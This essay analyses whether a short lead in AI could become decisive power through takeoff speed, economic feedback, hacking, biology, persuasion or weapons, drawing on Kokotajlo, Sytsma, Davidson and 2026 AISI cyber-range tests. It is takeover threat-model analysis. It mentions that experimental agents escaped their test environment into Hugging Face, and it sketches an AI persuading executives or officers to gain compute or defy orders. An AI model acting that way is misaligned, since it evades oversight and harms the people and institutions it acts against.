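In 2019 Kokotajlo argued that a lead of a few months could be decisive if progress were fast enough. He considered a takeoff that resembles the Industrial Revolution but runs 10 to 100 times faster, with many companies and countries taking part. He thought a country 30 years ahead of everyone else in technology could probably have taken over the world during the Industrial Revolution. The equivalent lead would be 3 years at 10 times the speed and about four months at 100 times.

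If progress is ten times as fast as before, a four-month lead equals forty months of progress at the old pace. That is well short of Kokotajlo's 30 years, which would require progress to be about 90 times as fast. But leads of between 0.3 and 3 years are fairly common in technology, and he saw a reasonable chance that a company could keep a lead for several years. Spies and leaks had undermined industrial leads because secrets had to be kept for decades across a whole economy, whereas a single AI company would have to keep its secrets for only a few years.

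He later found a mistake in this argument, which Kokotajlo (2021) explains in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*. (DSA stands for decisive strategic advantage.) He had confused being ahead in ideas with being ahead in time. The two are related like this:

lead in years = ideas ahead ÷ ideas the rival gains per year

Suppose a company has 100 ideas its rival lacks, and the rival gains 100 ideas a year, so the company is one year ahead. If everyone's research becomes ten times faster, the rival gains 1,000 ideas a year and the same 100-idea lead lasts about 37 days. To stay a year ahead, the company would need 1,000 ideas its rival lacks.

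Kokotajlo compares two companies that keep all their ideas secret to two identical cars accelerating onto a motorway. If one enters three seconds before the other, the distance between them grows as they speed up, but the second car stays three seconds behind. But most companies get the majority of their ideas from public research. If public research supplies 90% of the leader's new ideas, it acts like a strong wind providing 90% of the acceleration for both cars. The leader's advantage in ideas grows slightly, while its lead in time shrinks dramatically.

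He concluded that keeping a three-year lead throughout such a takeoff would be almost as hard as turning a three-year lead into a thirty-year one during the twentieth century. He thought this defeated the argument, but that a company doing 30% of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably still gain a decisive strategic advantage. He still expected spying and leaks to speed up less than research, but was no longer sure this would be enough to preserve the lead.

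One reader asked whether dominance might depend on the lead in ideas rather than the lead in time. Kokotajlo answered "Maybe" and admitted that his model was "a bit janky". If the lead in ideas is what counts, a company 100 ideas ahead is equally dangerous whether research is fast or slow.

The answer probably depends on what the company needs to do during its lead. Software can break into a network faster as AI systems improve, but factories, armies and parliaments will not speed up as much. If a takeover requires a year of building weapons, a lead of 37 days is too short, however much research progress the company makes in that time. Faster progress therefore helps a leader that can do nearly everything through computers, but hurts one that needs to change much in the physical world.

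### Ideas that nobody releases

People who take the single-breakthrough scenario seriously have good reason to discount the measured lags, because each one is counted from when a developer showed its model to outsiders. DeepSeek's 130 days began when OpenAI told the world that reinforcement learning could produce a much better reasoner. OpenAI must have had working versions earlier, so its private lead was longer. Epoch AI acknowledges that its four-month figure may be too low, partly because the leading companies don't always release their most capable models.

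At least one company has already delayed public access to a powerful system. According to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), Anthropic announced in April 2026 that Claude Mythos Preview could find software flaws by itself. Selected partners had already been using it to find and fix bugs, ahead of any public release. Anthropic did tell competitors what the model could do, but a company seeking to dominate might keep such a capability secret.

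Without an announcement, rivals would have no proof that the method works and no outputs to train on. Suppose OpenAI had kept its reasoning models secret and nobody else had found the idea. If competitors had kept gaining 6 points a year while OpenAI gained 14, the gap would have grown by 8 points every year. It might have grown more slowly, since companies that knew of nothing better would have put more effort into ordinary models.

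Byrnes's version makes the public record even less relevant, since rivals would have little to notice until the new AI was almost finished. If each training run took two weeks, a lead as short as DeepSeek's 130 days would leave time for about nine consecutive runs. But if the method needs only a gaming GPU, rivals who learned of it could build their own versions just as quickly, so nearly the whole lead would depend on keeping the idea secret.

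How long such a secret would last depends on why nobody had found the idea before. If the chance of discovery were the same every year, the second discovery would take about as long as the first. Byrnes's forecast of 5 to 25 years would then mean that the discoverer might have the idea to itself for a decade. If Merton was right that discoveries cluster once the groundwork exists, rivals could be only months behind. DeepSeek's work before o1 fits Merton's pattern, but reinforcement learning for language models was already a busy field, and Byrnes expects his idea to come from a neglected one.

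Secrecy also puts a company at a growing financial disadvantage. A company that sells nothing has to live on its investors' money, while in a fast-growing economy competitors that sell their technology can soon afford more chips and researchers. Kokotajlo lists this among the factors that could shorten a lead. AI companies have gone for years without making a profit, so a secret project might survive long enough. A government could pay for one with taxes and keep it secret for longer.

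## When a temporary lead grows instead of fading

A leader can take its time if its lead keeps growing. If its income from AI pays for enough chips and research, rivals might copy the original idea within six months and still fall further behind every year.

In *Decisive Economic Advantage* (2026), a report from the research organisation RAND, the economist Tobias Sytsma models when such a lead would grow and when it would fade. A decisive economic advantage is a lead that feedback in the economy widens until the follower cannot restore the balance. The advantage is in income, so it doesn't by itself give the leader power to make anyone obey.

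### A leader, a follower and three gaps

The model has a leader and a follower, which could be countries or groups of countries. They differ in three ways. The leader has better AI (the technology gap), uses AI for more of its work (the deployment gap), and has more chips, data centres and electricity to run it (the hardware gap).

Each of these gaps widens the others. Better AI is worth using more widely, and wider use produces data and experience that improve the AI. Both raise the leader's income, which pays for more hardware and so allows still wider use. Meanwhile the follower shrinks the gaps by copying the leader's technology and building its own data centres.

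In this model, an insight only gives the leader a head start, an extra advantage from outside that lasts 3, 6, 12 or 24 months and then fades. In a typical run, this might make the leader's technology about 65% better than the follower's after a year. The largest head start Sytsma considers makes it about seven times better after two years. Once the head start is over, only the feedback between the gaps matters.

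When hardware is plentiful, two equations describe what happens next:

dx/dt = Lx·x + B·z

dz/dt = R·x + Lz·z

Here x is the technology gap and z is the deployment gap. Lx and Lz give the rate at which each gap would grow or shrink by itself, and a negative number means that it shrinks. B measures how much wider use improves the technology, and R measures how much better technology widens its use. Both gaps fade only if

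Lx + Lz < 0 and Lx·Lz > B·R

In words, the forces that shrink the gaps have to be stronger than the loop between them.

Suppose Lx is −0.14, so that the technology gap would halve every five years by itself, and Lz is −0.20, so that Lx·Lz is 0.028. If B and R are both 0.1, then B·R is 0.01, which is below 0.028, and the lead fades. The feedback slows the fading, so the gaps take about 10.6 years to halve. If B and R are both 0.2, then B·R is 0.04, which is above 0.028, and the gaps grow, doubling about every 21.5 years. The lead switches from fading to growing when B and R are both about 0.17.

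The model measures gaps in logarithms, so doubling a gap squares the ratio between leader and follower. A leader with twice the follower's income would have four times as much after 21.5 years and sixteen times as much after 43. The table applies the two cases to leads of different sizes. (It assumes that investment responds quickly and that the gaps have settled into their long-run proportions.)

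| Leader's income at the start, compared with the follower's | After 20 years if B = R = 0.1 | After 20 years if B = R = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 times | 1.03 times | 1.2 times |
| 2 times | 1.2 times | 3.7 times |
| 10 times | 1.9 times | 80 times |

The size of the original idea doesn't affect whether the lead grows or fades. Even a tenfold lead mostly disappears when feedback is weak, and even a 10% lead grows when feedback is stronger. But size strongly affects how soon the lead becomes dangerous. With the stronger feedback, a 10% lead would take about 120 years to become a hundredfold one.

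Leads have grown slowly before. According to Coefficient Giving's *The Staggering Welfare Consequences of Catch-Up Growth After AI* (2026), Britain's income per head was about five times Mali's in 1800 and is about 25 times Mali's today. On the model's logarithmic scale, this gap took two centuries to double. The White House's *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026) asks whether AI could separate countries as the Industrial Revolution did.

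Besides giving the leader a head start, an insight can change the feedback itself. If somebody discovered how to make AI systems do nearly all AI research, Lx might go from negative to positive. A small idea that did this would be more dangerous than a large one that only made the leader's AI better for a while.

### Three ways a lead can grow

If a better AI system speeds up the leader's AI research enough to outweigh copying by the follower, Lx is positive and the technology gap widens on its own. Lz is always negative in the simulations, so Lx·Lz is then negative and can't exceed B·R. Any positive Lx is therefore enough to make the lead grow.

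In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) agree with Cunningham and colleagues that automated AI research can't yet sustain an acceleration by itself. Even once it can, Lx need not be positive, because Lx describes the gap between two competitors, and a follower that automates its research a few months later will speed up too. The gap grows only if the leader keeps much of the benefit to itself.

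**Use improves AI.** Even if technology leaks steadily to the follower, the lead can grow when B·R is larger than Lx·Lz. Sytsma calls this the development flywheel. A company whose AI handles millions of office jobs sees how those jobs are done, improves its AI, and wins more customers.

Economists disagree about how long such a loop can continue. *Data-Driven Automation* (2026) finds that the final level of automation depends partly on how quickly additional data loses its value. *An Economy of AI Agents* (2025) is more open to the loop continuing. It distinguishes learning to do a job from using data to improve predictions, where the benefits of more data are known to diminish. It also suggests that the limits on a company's growth may come from its people, and might not apply to a company run by AI agents.

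**Income buys hardware.** A shortage of chips at first holds the leader back, because it can't use its AI as widely as it would like. But if the leader spends its extra income on chips faster than the follower can, the shortage starts to protect its lead. With M for how strongly extra income increases hardware, and Lh for the rate at which the hardware gap changes by itself, the lead grows if

B·M > Lx·(Lh + M)

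Suppose Lx is −0.14 and Lh is −0.20. If M is 0.1, which means investing roughly 10% of national income in AI infrastructure, B only has to exceed 0.14. If M is 0.01, or roughly 1% of national income, B has to exceed 2.7, far above any value in the simulations. This route therefore needs spending on the scale of a war effort. By Sytsma's figures, worldwide spending on cloud infrastructure in late 2025 was about 0.4% of world output.

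### What the simulations found

Nobody knows the values of these numbers, so Sytsma ran the model 4,000 times with values drawn at random from wide ranges. Some ranges have a basis in history, such as the one for Lz, which comes partly from how quickly people adopted smartphones. The ranges for B and R, both from 0 to 1, have no such basis.

He then counted how often the leader's income reached 100 times the follower's within 20 years. The table shows the results when investment responds quickly.

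| Length of head start | Lead fades | Lead grows but stays below a hundredfold | Lead reaches a hundredfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 20% | 34% | 46% |
| 6 months | 20% | 27% | 53% |
| 12 months | 21% | 23% | 57% |
| 24 months | 22% | 16% | 62% |

A longer head start made extreme outcomes more common, but the share of leads that faded stayed at about a fifth. When investment responded slowly, between 39% and 58% of runs reached a hundredfold gap. Many growing leads were still small after 20 years. When a lead grew but stayed below a hundredfold, the leader was only about 30% richer on average.

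A hundredfold gap is an extreme threshold. Starting from equal incomes, the leader's economy would have to grow about 26 percentage points faster than the follower's every year for two decades. In August 2026, a group of economists and others bet on whether American output per head would grow by at least 15% in any single year by the end of 2033. Marginal Revolution's *A Big Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) reports that the sceptics Benjamin Moll and Andrew Ho staked $240,000 against $60,000 that it wouldn't.

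About half of all the runs reached a hundredfold gap, but most of that result comes from the range chosen for Lx. The range runs from −0.30 to 0.50, so about 62% of random draws are positive, and a positive value means assuming that AI improving AI widens the gap. These draws produced 1,942 of the 2,024 hundredfold gaps. That works out to about 78% of the runs with a positive Lx and only about 5% of the others. Someone who thought there was a 20% chance that Lx is positive, and accepted everything else, would expect a hundredfold gap in about 20% of cases instead of half.

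The upper limit of 0.50 is a rough guess. Sytsma starts from an estimate that AI software doubles in efficiency every six months, and supposes that automated research makes this four times as fast for the leader alone. He then assumes that half of this progress matters for the economy and that a quarter of the speed-up stays with the leader. On these assumptions, the gap widens by about 0.5 a year. But the model multiplies this number by the size of the gap, so a leader already far ahead pulls away much faster than the calculation supports.

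Of the 82 hundredfold gaps that arose without AI improving AI, 80 came from reinvestment in hardware and two from the development flywheel. A flywheel usually runs short of chips before the gap reaches a hundredfold. In an online summary of his report, also called *Decisive Economic Advantage*, Sytsma puts the median time to a hundredfold gap at about 10 years with AI improving AI and 14.5 years without it, though the fastest took three years.

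### Whether the follower can stop it

Sytsma also simulated two responses that the follower begins when the leader's income is five times its own. In "full-stack denial", the follower slows the leader's research and limits its access to chips. In "ecosystem containment", the follower tries to keep the leader's AI out of other countries' markets.

| Strongest version of each response | Hundredfold gaps prevented where AI improves AI | Hundredfold gaps prevented elsewhere |
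|---|---|---|
| Full-stack denial | 12% | 93% |
| Ecosystem containment | 1% | 19% |

The results where AI improves AI are poor partly because the simulated response was mild. Even the strongest version lowered Lx by only 0.06. Positive values of Lx range up to 0.50, so nearly nine in ten of them would stay positive. A follower that could destroy the leader's data centres would change Lx by much more, but the model leaves out military action.

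Strong denial by the follower prevented about a quarter of the hundredfold gaps in cases where AI improves AI, if it began early enough. Sytsma concludes that timing matters more than force. This is less clear in cases where AI doesn't improve AI, because strong denial worked about equally well over a range of early starting points.

### Catch-up and other things the model leaves out

The model's most important simplification is that the follower closes the same fraction of the gap each year, however far behind it is. In reality, catching up can get easier as the gap widens because the follower has more to copy. *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* (2026) finds that AI developers improve more in the areas where they lag.

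Sytsma acknowledges that stronger catch-up would turn some endlessly growing gaps into large but limited ones. In the slowly diverging case of the worked example, the income gap y (the natural log of the income ratio) grows at 0.032·y a year. If catch-up removed an extra 0.02·y² each year, the gap would stop growing at y = 1.6, with the leader about five times as rich as the follower. But if AI improving AI made the gap grow at 0.5·y, the same extra catch-up would not stop it until the leader was tens of billions of times as rich. Stronger catch-up could therefore prevent slow divergence but do little to limit the gap created by an intelligence explosion.

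Catch-up can also be slow even when ideas flow freely. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, considers a follower six months behind that gets 81% of its initial progress from the leader's ideas. If the leader stops completely, the follower still needs twelve months to draw level, because it has less and less to copy as it gets closer. With as much computing power as the leader, it would need only 4.4 months. (These numbers come from an illustrative scenario and are not measurements.)

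In Sytsma's model, the gap between systems can grow without limit, but many abilities have a maximum. If two AI systems are learning to diagnose a disease, both will eventually be nearly perfect, and being years ahead will then be worth little. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) discusses this argument and observes that conclusions about who benefits from more computing power depend on which abilities one cares about. A leader gains more in open-ended contests such as trading or war, where success depends on being better than an opponent.

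Sytsma also assumes that AI can replace people in every kind of work. If people remain necessary for some tasks, additional AI adds less to income, and a lead in AI takes longer to become a lead in wealth. This could slow the divergence but wouldn't necessarily prevent it. Sytsma keeps the model's coefficients constant, leaves out alliances and third countries, and assumes that the leader never loses control of its AI.

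It also leaves out the possibility that the leader needs its rivals. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* describes a scenario in which neither of two competing blocs has enough feedback to sustain an acceleration alone, but they can sustain one by exchanging advances. A leader that cut off this exchange to protect its lead would also slow itself down.

### Whether one country could outgrow the rest

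Davidson (2025), in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?*, reaches a similar possibility by a different argument. He starts with artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any work people can, with robots for the physical part. More output then pays for more AI and robots, which produce more output, so growth keeps speeding up.

Suppose one country's economy is 50% larger than another's and both grow at 3% a year. The larger one is about 14 years ahead. If both follow the same accelerating path, it stays 14 years ahead, but the ratio between their sizes rises. Once the leader's economy has doubled every two years for 14 years, or seven times, it is 128 times as large as the other and produces over 99% of their combined output. This can happen without either country attacking the other.

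Trade makes it harder for a leading country to outgrow the rest of the world. The United States produces about a quarter of world output, and if it stopped trading, other countries could still trade among themselves and grow faster. Davidson therefore thinks that a country or group of allies needs more than half of world output before it can outgrow everyone else. He finds it plausible that AI could bring the United States past half, because Britain's share rose from 1% to 8% between 1500 and 1900. A similar change in the ratio between the American economy and the rest would give the United States about 72%. But Britain's rise took four centuries and still left 92% of the world economy elsewhere.

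The United States also might not be the country that benefits. In a simulation from *Modeling AI-Driven Production and Competitiveness* (2025), the United States keeps its lead while AI mainly assists people, but China gains ground once AI works independently and the number of AI agents matters more.

Davidson thinks copying is the strongest objection to his argument. AI systems would be most valuable when combined with factories and workers, and most of these are outside the United States. American companies would compete to sell their AI to, say, German manufacturers, so many of the new robots would be built in Germany. To stop this, the American government would have to ban profitable sales, and Davidson isn't sure it would. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) goes further and rejects the assumption that a temporary speed advantage becomes permanent, citing how quickly Chinese models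 have approached American ones.

Kokotajlo disagreed with Davidson in the comments on *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* He argued that people will take about as long as ever to study and copy a foreign product, even if the country that made it is advancing 100 times faster than before. Davidson replied that the copying country would have AI too. Kokotajlo agreed that copying would speed up almost as much as invention if both countries had equally good AI, but he expected the copying country's AI to be far worse.

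How much a lead matters depends on the speed of takeoff. Davidson estimated that in an intelligence explosion like the one in *AI 2027*, a six-month lead could mean a millionfold difference in effective compute, and he agreed that copying the leader might then be too slow. But he expected the explosion to run out eventually, which would let followers get equally good AI. He thought they could still catch up if building the new factories and robots took many more years. Kokotajlo thought the leader would already be building them during the explosion and could have more than half of the world economy by then.

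A single company would have a harder task. Davidson imagines one that briefly has a monopoly on the best AI and acquires $1 trillion in factories, machines and other physical capital. The rest of the world has about $400 trillion. To overtake it within nine months, the company would have to double its capital every month, reaching $512 trillion after nine doublings. Davidson first estimated that physical capital would take about a year to double after AGI, and Forethought's *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* gives roughly the same figure. At that rate, the company would need more than eight and a half years, even if nobody else's capital grew.

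He now thinks faster doubling is more plausible than he did at first, because the company's AI would be much better by the end of an intelligence explosion than at the beginning. He still considers success unlikely. The company would have to keep its monopoly the whole time, and its government would have strong reasons to intervene before the company owned more industry than all countries combined.

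## Turning an advantage in one domain into power over others

Even a very successful company would need years to outgrow the rest of the world. Force could be quicker, because a company that can disable other people's networks, weapons or governments doesn't have to own more than they do.

### What a decisive use requires

A new ability gives its owner lasting control only if it works at full scale the first time, it prevents retaliation, and the owner can hold on to the gains.

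Attackers get few second chances because using an ability reveals it. Nobody can rehearse an attack on every major government, and a partial attempt would show defenders which weaknesses to fix.

Victims can also strike back in domains that the attacker didn't choose. A government whose computer networks have failed can still bomb a company's data centres or, if it has nuclear weapons, use them. The attacker has to prevent all of these responses, and being the world's best hacker helps with only some of them.

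Keeping power is a separate problem from gaining it. Stuxnet, a computer program that most experts attribute to the United States and Israel, destroyed roughly a thousand of Iran's uranium centrifuges around 2010, but Iran replaced them and went on enriching uranium. Controlling a country requires collecting taxes, running the power grid and punishing disobedience for years, which today takes many people's cooperation. AI systems and robots might eventually do this work, but whoever owned them would be far ahead in much more than one domain.

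Causing a catastrophe is easier than gaining control because it requires fewer successes. Suppose an attacker has n targets and a chance q of succeeding against each:

P(at least one success) = 1 − (1 − q)^n

P(success against all) = q^n

If an attacker has an independent 50% chance of success against each of ten targets, the chance of at least one success is 99.9%, and the chance of succeeding against all ten is 0.1%. One success may be enough to kill millions of people. Someone who wants control needs to succeed against nearly all ten, since a single surviving opponent with a nuclear arsenal could undo the result. An AI system could therefore have a major strategic advantage long before it had a decisive one.

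The two chances get closer if the targets share a weakness. If all ten use the same flawed software, an attack might work on all of them or on none, and both chances would be 50%. A breakthrough that exposes a weakness shared by every rival is therefore much more dangerous than one that makes each attack a little easier.

As Sotala stressed, the danger also depends on the defences. A system that can defeat the network protections of 2025 is a serious threat while most networks still rely on them, but much less of one after those networks are upgraded. An attacker could cause a catastrophe by hitting a weak but important target, such as a poorly protected water system, whereas taking control would require overcoming the strongest targets as well. Better security for ordinary organisations could therefore prevent a great deal of harm, even if a few well-defended armies already make domination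 impossible.

### A sudden lead in hacking

In 2026, one developer gained a sudden lead in cyber capability, and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI, measured it. AISI builds simulated company networks, called cyber ranges, in which an AI model tries to carry out a complete attack. One of them, The Last Ones, has 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours.

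In April, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model. It also completed 73% of AISI's expert-level tasks, which test one skill at a time. No model could complete any of these tasks before April 2025.

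Anthropic didn't have this ability to itself for long. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported in May that OpenAI's GPT-5.5, another April 2026 model, also finished The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts. By then, a newer version of Mythos Preview had finished it in 6 of 10. It was also the first model to complete AISI's other range, Cooling Tower, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts.

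Specialists disagree about whether this was a jump. In November 2025, AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks models could complete was doubling every 8 months, and in February it revised the estimate to 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were well above both trends. AISI can't tell how far above, because both models completed nearly all of its longest tasks. It also doesn't know whether they were an exception or the start of a faster trend.

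The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group whose members include Anthropic and OpenAI, considers the new models roughly on trend. It cites an early 2025 forecast that the best score on a difficult programming test would rise from about 60% to 87% within a year. Mythos Preview scored 93%. At the forecast pace of 27 points a year, the extra 6 points equal less than three months of progress. Programming isn't the same as hacking, but the Forum says the ability to find real software flaws was also on trend.

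In July, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compared two open-weight models with earlier closed ones. On short tasks, the better of the two, GLM-5.2, matched a closed model released four months earlier, and on cyber ranges it matched one released almost seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, open-weight models had lagged by 6 to 10 months.

But the closed models in this comparison were older than Mythos Preview, so the 4 to 7 months don't show how long its lead would last. British and American government testers judged Moonshot's Kimi K3, which came out on 16 July, significantly weaker than the latest closed models (UK AISI and CAISI, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). So more than three months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, no open model that AISI had tested was known to match it.

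In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI announced on 7 August that it couldn't rule out "critical" cyber capabilities, a level defined in its own safety rules, in its next model, GPT-6 Astra. On 1 September, it concluded that Astra had reached that level, the first of its models to do so. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), a model at this level can, with the right tools and access, find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

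An outside assessment by Irregular, a company that tests the security risks of AI models, was more restrained. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* found that Astra could pose a meaningful risk to real systems but didn't succeed against fully hardened targets. Astra scored 100% on finding and exploiting flaws, up from 85% for OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, and 52% on avoiding detection, compared with Sol's 51%. The detection score may matter more for an attacker who has to prevent retaliation.

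### Giving defenders a head start

Both developers restricted access and tried to help defenders first. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April, it had no plans for a general release. Through *Project Glasswing* (2026), it gave the model to eleven large organisations, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 others that build or maintain critical software. It also offered up to $100 million in free use of the model and donated $4 million to groups that protect open-source software.

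The model had already found thousands of serious software flaws that the developers didn't know about, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security.

Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that by 2 June about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, and Anthropic was adding around 150 organisations. In October, Anthropic introduced three levels of access for security professionals who meet its conditions. These figures are Anthropic's own, and somebody still has to fix each flaw after a model finds it.

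OpenAI limited access to Astra's strongest cyber tools and planned a more restricted version for everyone else. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that the company expected its safeguards to interrupt some legitimate work. In an action plan, OpenAI argued against both releasing such abilities without restriction and confining them to a few organisations, because many organisations have to defend themselves.

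OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, published on 21 October, calls the present a "defender's window", a limited time to strengthen protections before advanced hacking abilities become widely available. Going by AISI's figures for earlier models, the window might last 4 to 7 months. That may be too short, since Anthropic thinks securing the world's computer systems could take years.

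### Attacks and tests since October

On 21 October, security firms disclosed critical flaws in PHP, a programming language behind roughly 70% of websites. They had found the flaws with the help of AI. The web security company Cloudflare then saw hacking attempts rise into the millions, according to The Straits Times' *Decoys, safe AI hacking help cyberdefenders counter AI-powered attacks*. It isn't clear whether the attackers used AI. Either way, once defenders announce a flaw, attackers can exploit it until website owners fix it, and many owners are slow to do so.

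In November, Google reported that criminals had, for the first time to its knowledge, fully automated the discovery and exploitation of software flaws (Khaama Press' *Autonomous Cyberattacks*). But the attackers generally weren't using new methods. Google's chief threat analyst explained in Hindustan Times' *Threat actors using AI to mount cyberattacks, often without human help* that they mostly went after known flaws that organisations hadn't fixed, but much faster and on a much larger scale.

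Defenders also have some advantages. The security company Horizon3 placed decoys, such as fake login details, in test networks. The 21 AI models it tested fell for them 78.5% of the time, compared with 37% for human hackers. Another company, Ensign InfoSecurity, tested ten leading models. All of them could get into a test system, but at least half struggled to move through it consistently afterwards. Both sets of results come from companies that sell security services, and newer models may be harder to fool.

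On 1 December, AISI published results from a much harder range, Zero Energy, in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). Unlike The Last Ones, this network has strong security controls, and its designers didn't deliberately leave a way in. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that weren't cut short by a technical problem. GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded.

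| Model | Simulated network | Successful runs | Reported in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 | April |
| GPT-5.5 | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 | May |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 | May |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | Cooling Tower | 3 of 10 | May |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Zero Energy | None | December |
| GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | 11 of 11 | December |
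| GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 | December |

The median successful run took GPT-6.2 Astra 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. But Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists several ways the test was easier than a real attack. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, a mistake in setting up the network let the models start further inside it than intended, and there was no security team to notice and respond.

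Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre therefore warned against treating the results as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation. But he added, in Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones. He advised organisations to fix flaws within hours instead of days, disconnect systems that don't need the internet, and practise recovering from an attack.

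### Why the lead did not become dominance

The simplest explanation is that nobody tried to dominate. Anthropic and OpenAI used their models to find flaws and sell services. Their restraint is weak evidence of what a hostile government, or an AI system acting for itself, could have done with the same lead.

If someone had secretly owned Mythos Preview in April, they would have known about thousands of flaws that nobody else knew about, in software that nearly everyone uses, and could have used them to do enormous damage. But that might not have given them power over others. Anthropic estimates that cybercrime might already cost the world around $500 billion a year, yet cybercriminals don't govern any major country.

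Reliability would have been an obstacle to gaining control. Mythos Preview succeeded in 30% of its attempts at The Last Ones. At that rate, the chance of getting through ten such networks, each on the first try, is about 0.0006% if the attempts are independent. An attacker could try again, but each failure might raise an alarm.

GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra are much more reliable, having succeeded in all 23 of their completed runs. If we pool those runs as though they came from a single system, the true success rate could still be as low as 88% at the 95% confidence level. At that rate, the models would have about a 28% chance of getting through ten equally difficult networks on the first try. All 23 runs were also against the same network, so nobody knows how reliable the models would be against others.

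The lead was also too short for most plans that involve the physical world. GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview's first result on The Last Ones within weeks. If Anthropic had kept its model secret, it might have stayed ahead of some rivals for longer, but OpenAI was already close to the same ability.

Finally, the leading companies remained subject to governments, including OpenAI, whose AI could break into a hardened test network. In July, experimental OpenAI agents escaped their testing environment and got into parts of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Khaama Press reports that California's attorney general sued OpenAI in November, accusing it of inadequate safeguards. OpenAI rejects the accusations.

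### Biology

A biological weapon could cause a catastrophe without giving its user any control. A disease that spreads easily could cross borders and kill the attacker's own people. To rule the survivors, the attacker would have to secretly protect its supporters in advance.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) provides the best direct evidence on whether AI helps inexperienced people with laboratory work. In this randomised trial, 153 novices were given laboratory tasks related to work with viruses. One group could use only the internet, and the other could also use language models. In the group with AI, 5.2% completed the main series of tasks, compared with 6.6% in the group without it.

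Four people in one group and five in the other finished, too few for the trial to detect anything but a very large effect on completion. The group with AI did slightly better on most individual tasks. Hong and colleagues estimate that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, but the plausible range runs from 0.74 to 2.62 times, so the help may have been useful or slightly harmful.

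More than nine in ten participants in the trial failed even with good instructions available, so the bottleneck was practical skill. But they used models from mid-2025, so the trial doesn't show what a better model could do. It also didn't cover experts, who already have the practical skill and might gain more from new ideas. A state programme with trained staff and an AI far ahead in biology would be very different.

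Defenders can make an attack harder by checking orders for dangerous genetic material, and they can limit the damage by detecting outbreaks early and stockpiling protective equipment. AI can help design vaccines, but factories still have to make them and people still have to receive them. In 2020, about eleven months passed between the publication of the coronavirus's genetic sequence and the first approval of a thoroughly tested vaccine. An attacker only has to spread a disease faster than that, which is one reason an advantage in biology is more useful for destruction than for control.

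### Persuasion

Persuasion might avoid retaliation because people who have changed their minds don't fight back. An AI system that could persuade voters, officials or soldiers might also hold power without force.

In experiments, AI is already very good at persuading people. *AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans* (2026), by Hackenburg and colleagues, including researchers from AISI and Oxford, reports that AI systems were more persuasive than champion debaters. The systems were also nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money.

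But changing someone's opinion in a conversation doesn't give the persuader control over that person. An experiment also supplies something that a political campaign has to find, which is a person willing to listen. Suppose a candidate trails by 2 million votes and one conversation in 25 changes a vote. Switching a million votes would then take 25 million conversations. An AI system could easily hold that many, but it would have trouble getting 25 million people to take part without its opponents finding out. (These numbers are only an illustration.)

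Opponents can use their own AI to counter the leader's system, unless that system is far more persuasive than theirs. They can also check its claims. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg et al., 2025) found experimentally that the methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. Exposing false claims might weaken a campaign, though many people would never see the corrections.

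A smaller audience would be easier to reach. An AI system might need to persuade only a few executives to give it more computing power, or a few officers not to obey an order. The donation experiment is weak evidence about whether it could, because giving away a little money is very different from betraying an employer. Organisations can require several people to approve an important decision, so that persuading one isn't enough.

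### New weapons and nuclear deterrence

A sudden lead in weapons design comes closest to the traditional idea of a decisive advantage. RAND's *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems* (2025), by Jim Mitre and Joel Predd, lists "wonder weapons" first. One of its examples is an AI so good at finding weaknesses in an enemy's computer systems that it could disable the enemy's ability to retaliate with a cyberattack.

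This would still leave nuclear weapons. A state with a secure nuclear arsenal can threaten unacceptable damage even after it has lost a war in every other domain. An attacker that wants to dominate such a state has to destroy or disable nearly all of its weapons before it can use them. If the attacker has the same independent chance of destroying each launcher, the chance of destroying all of them is the earlier q^n:

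| Chance of destroying each launcher | All of 10 | All of 50 | All of 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 35% | 0.5% | Almost zero |
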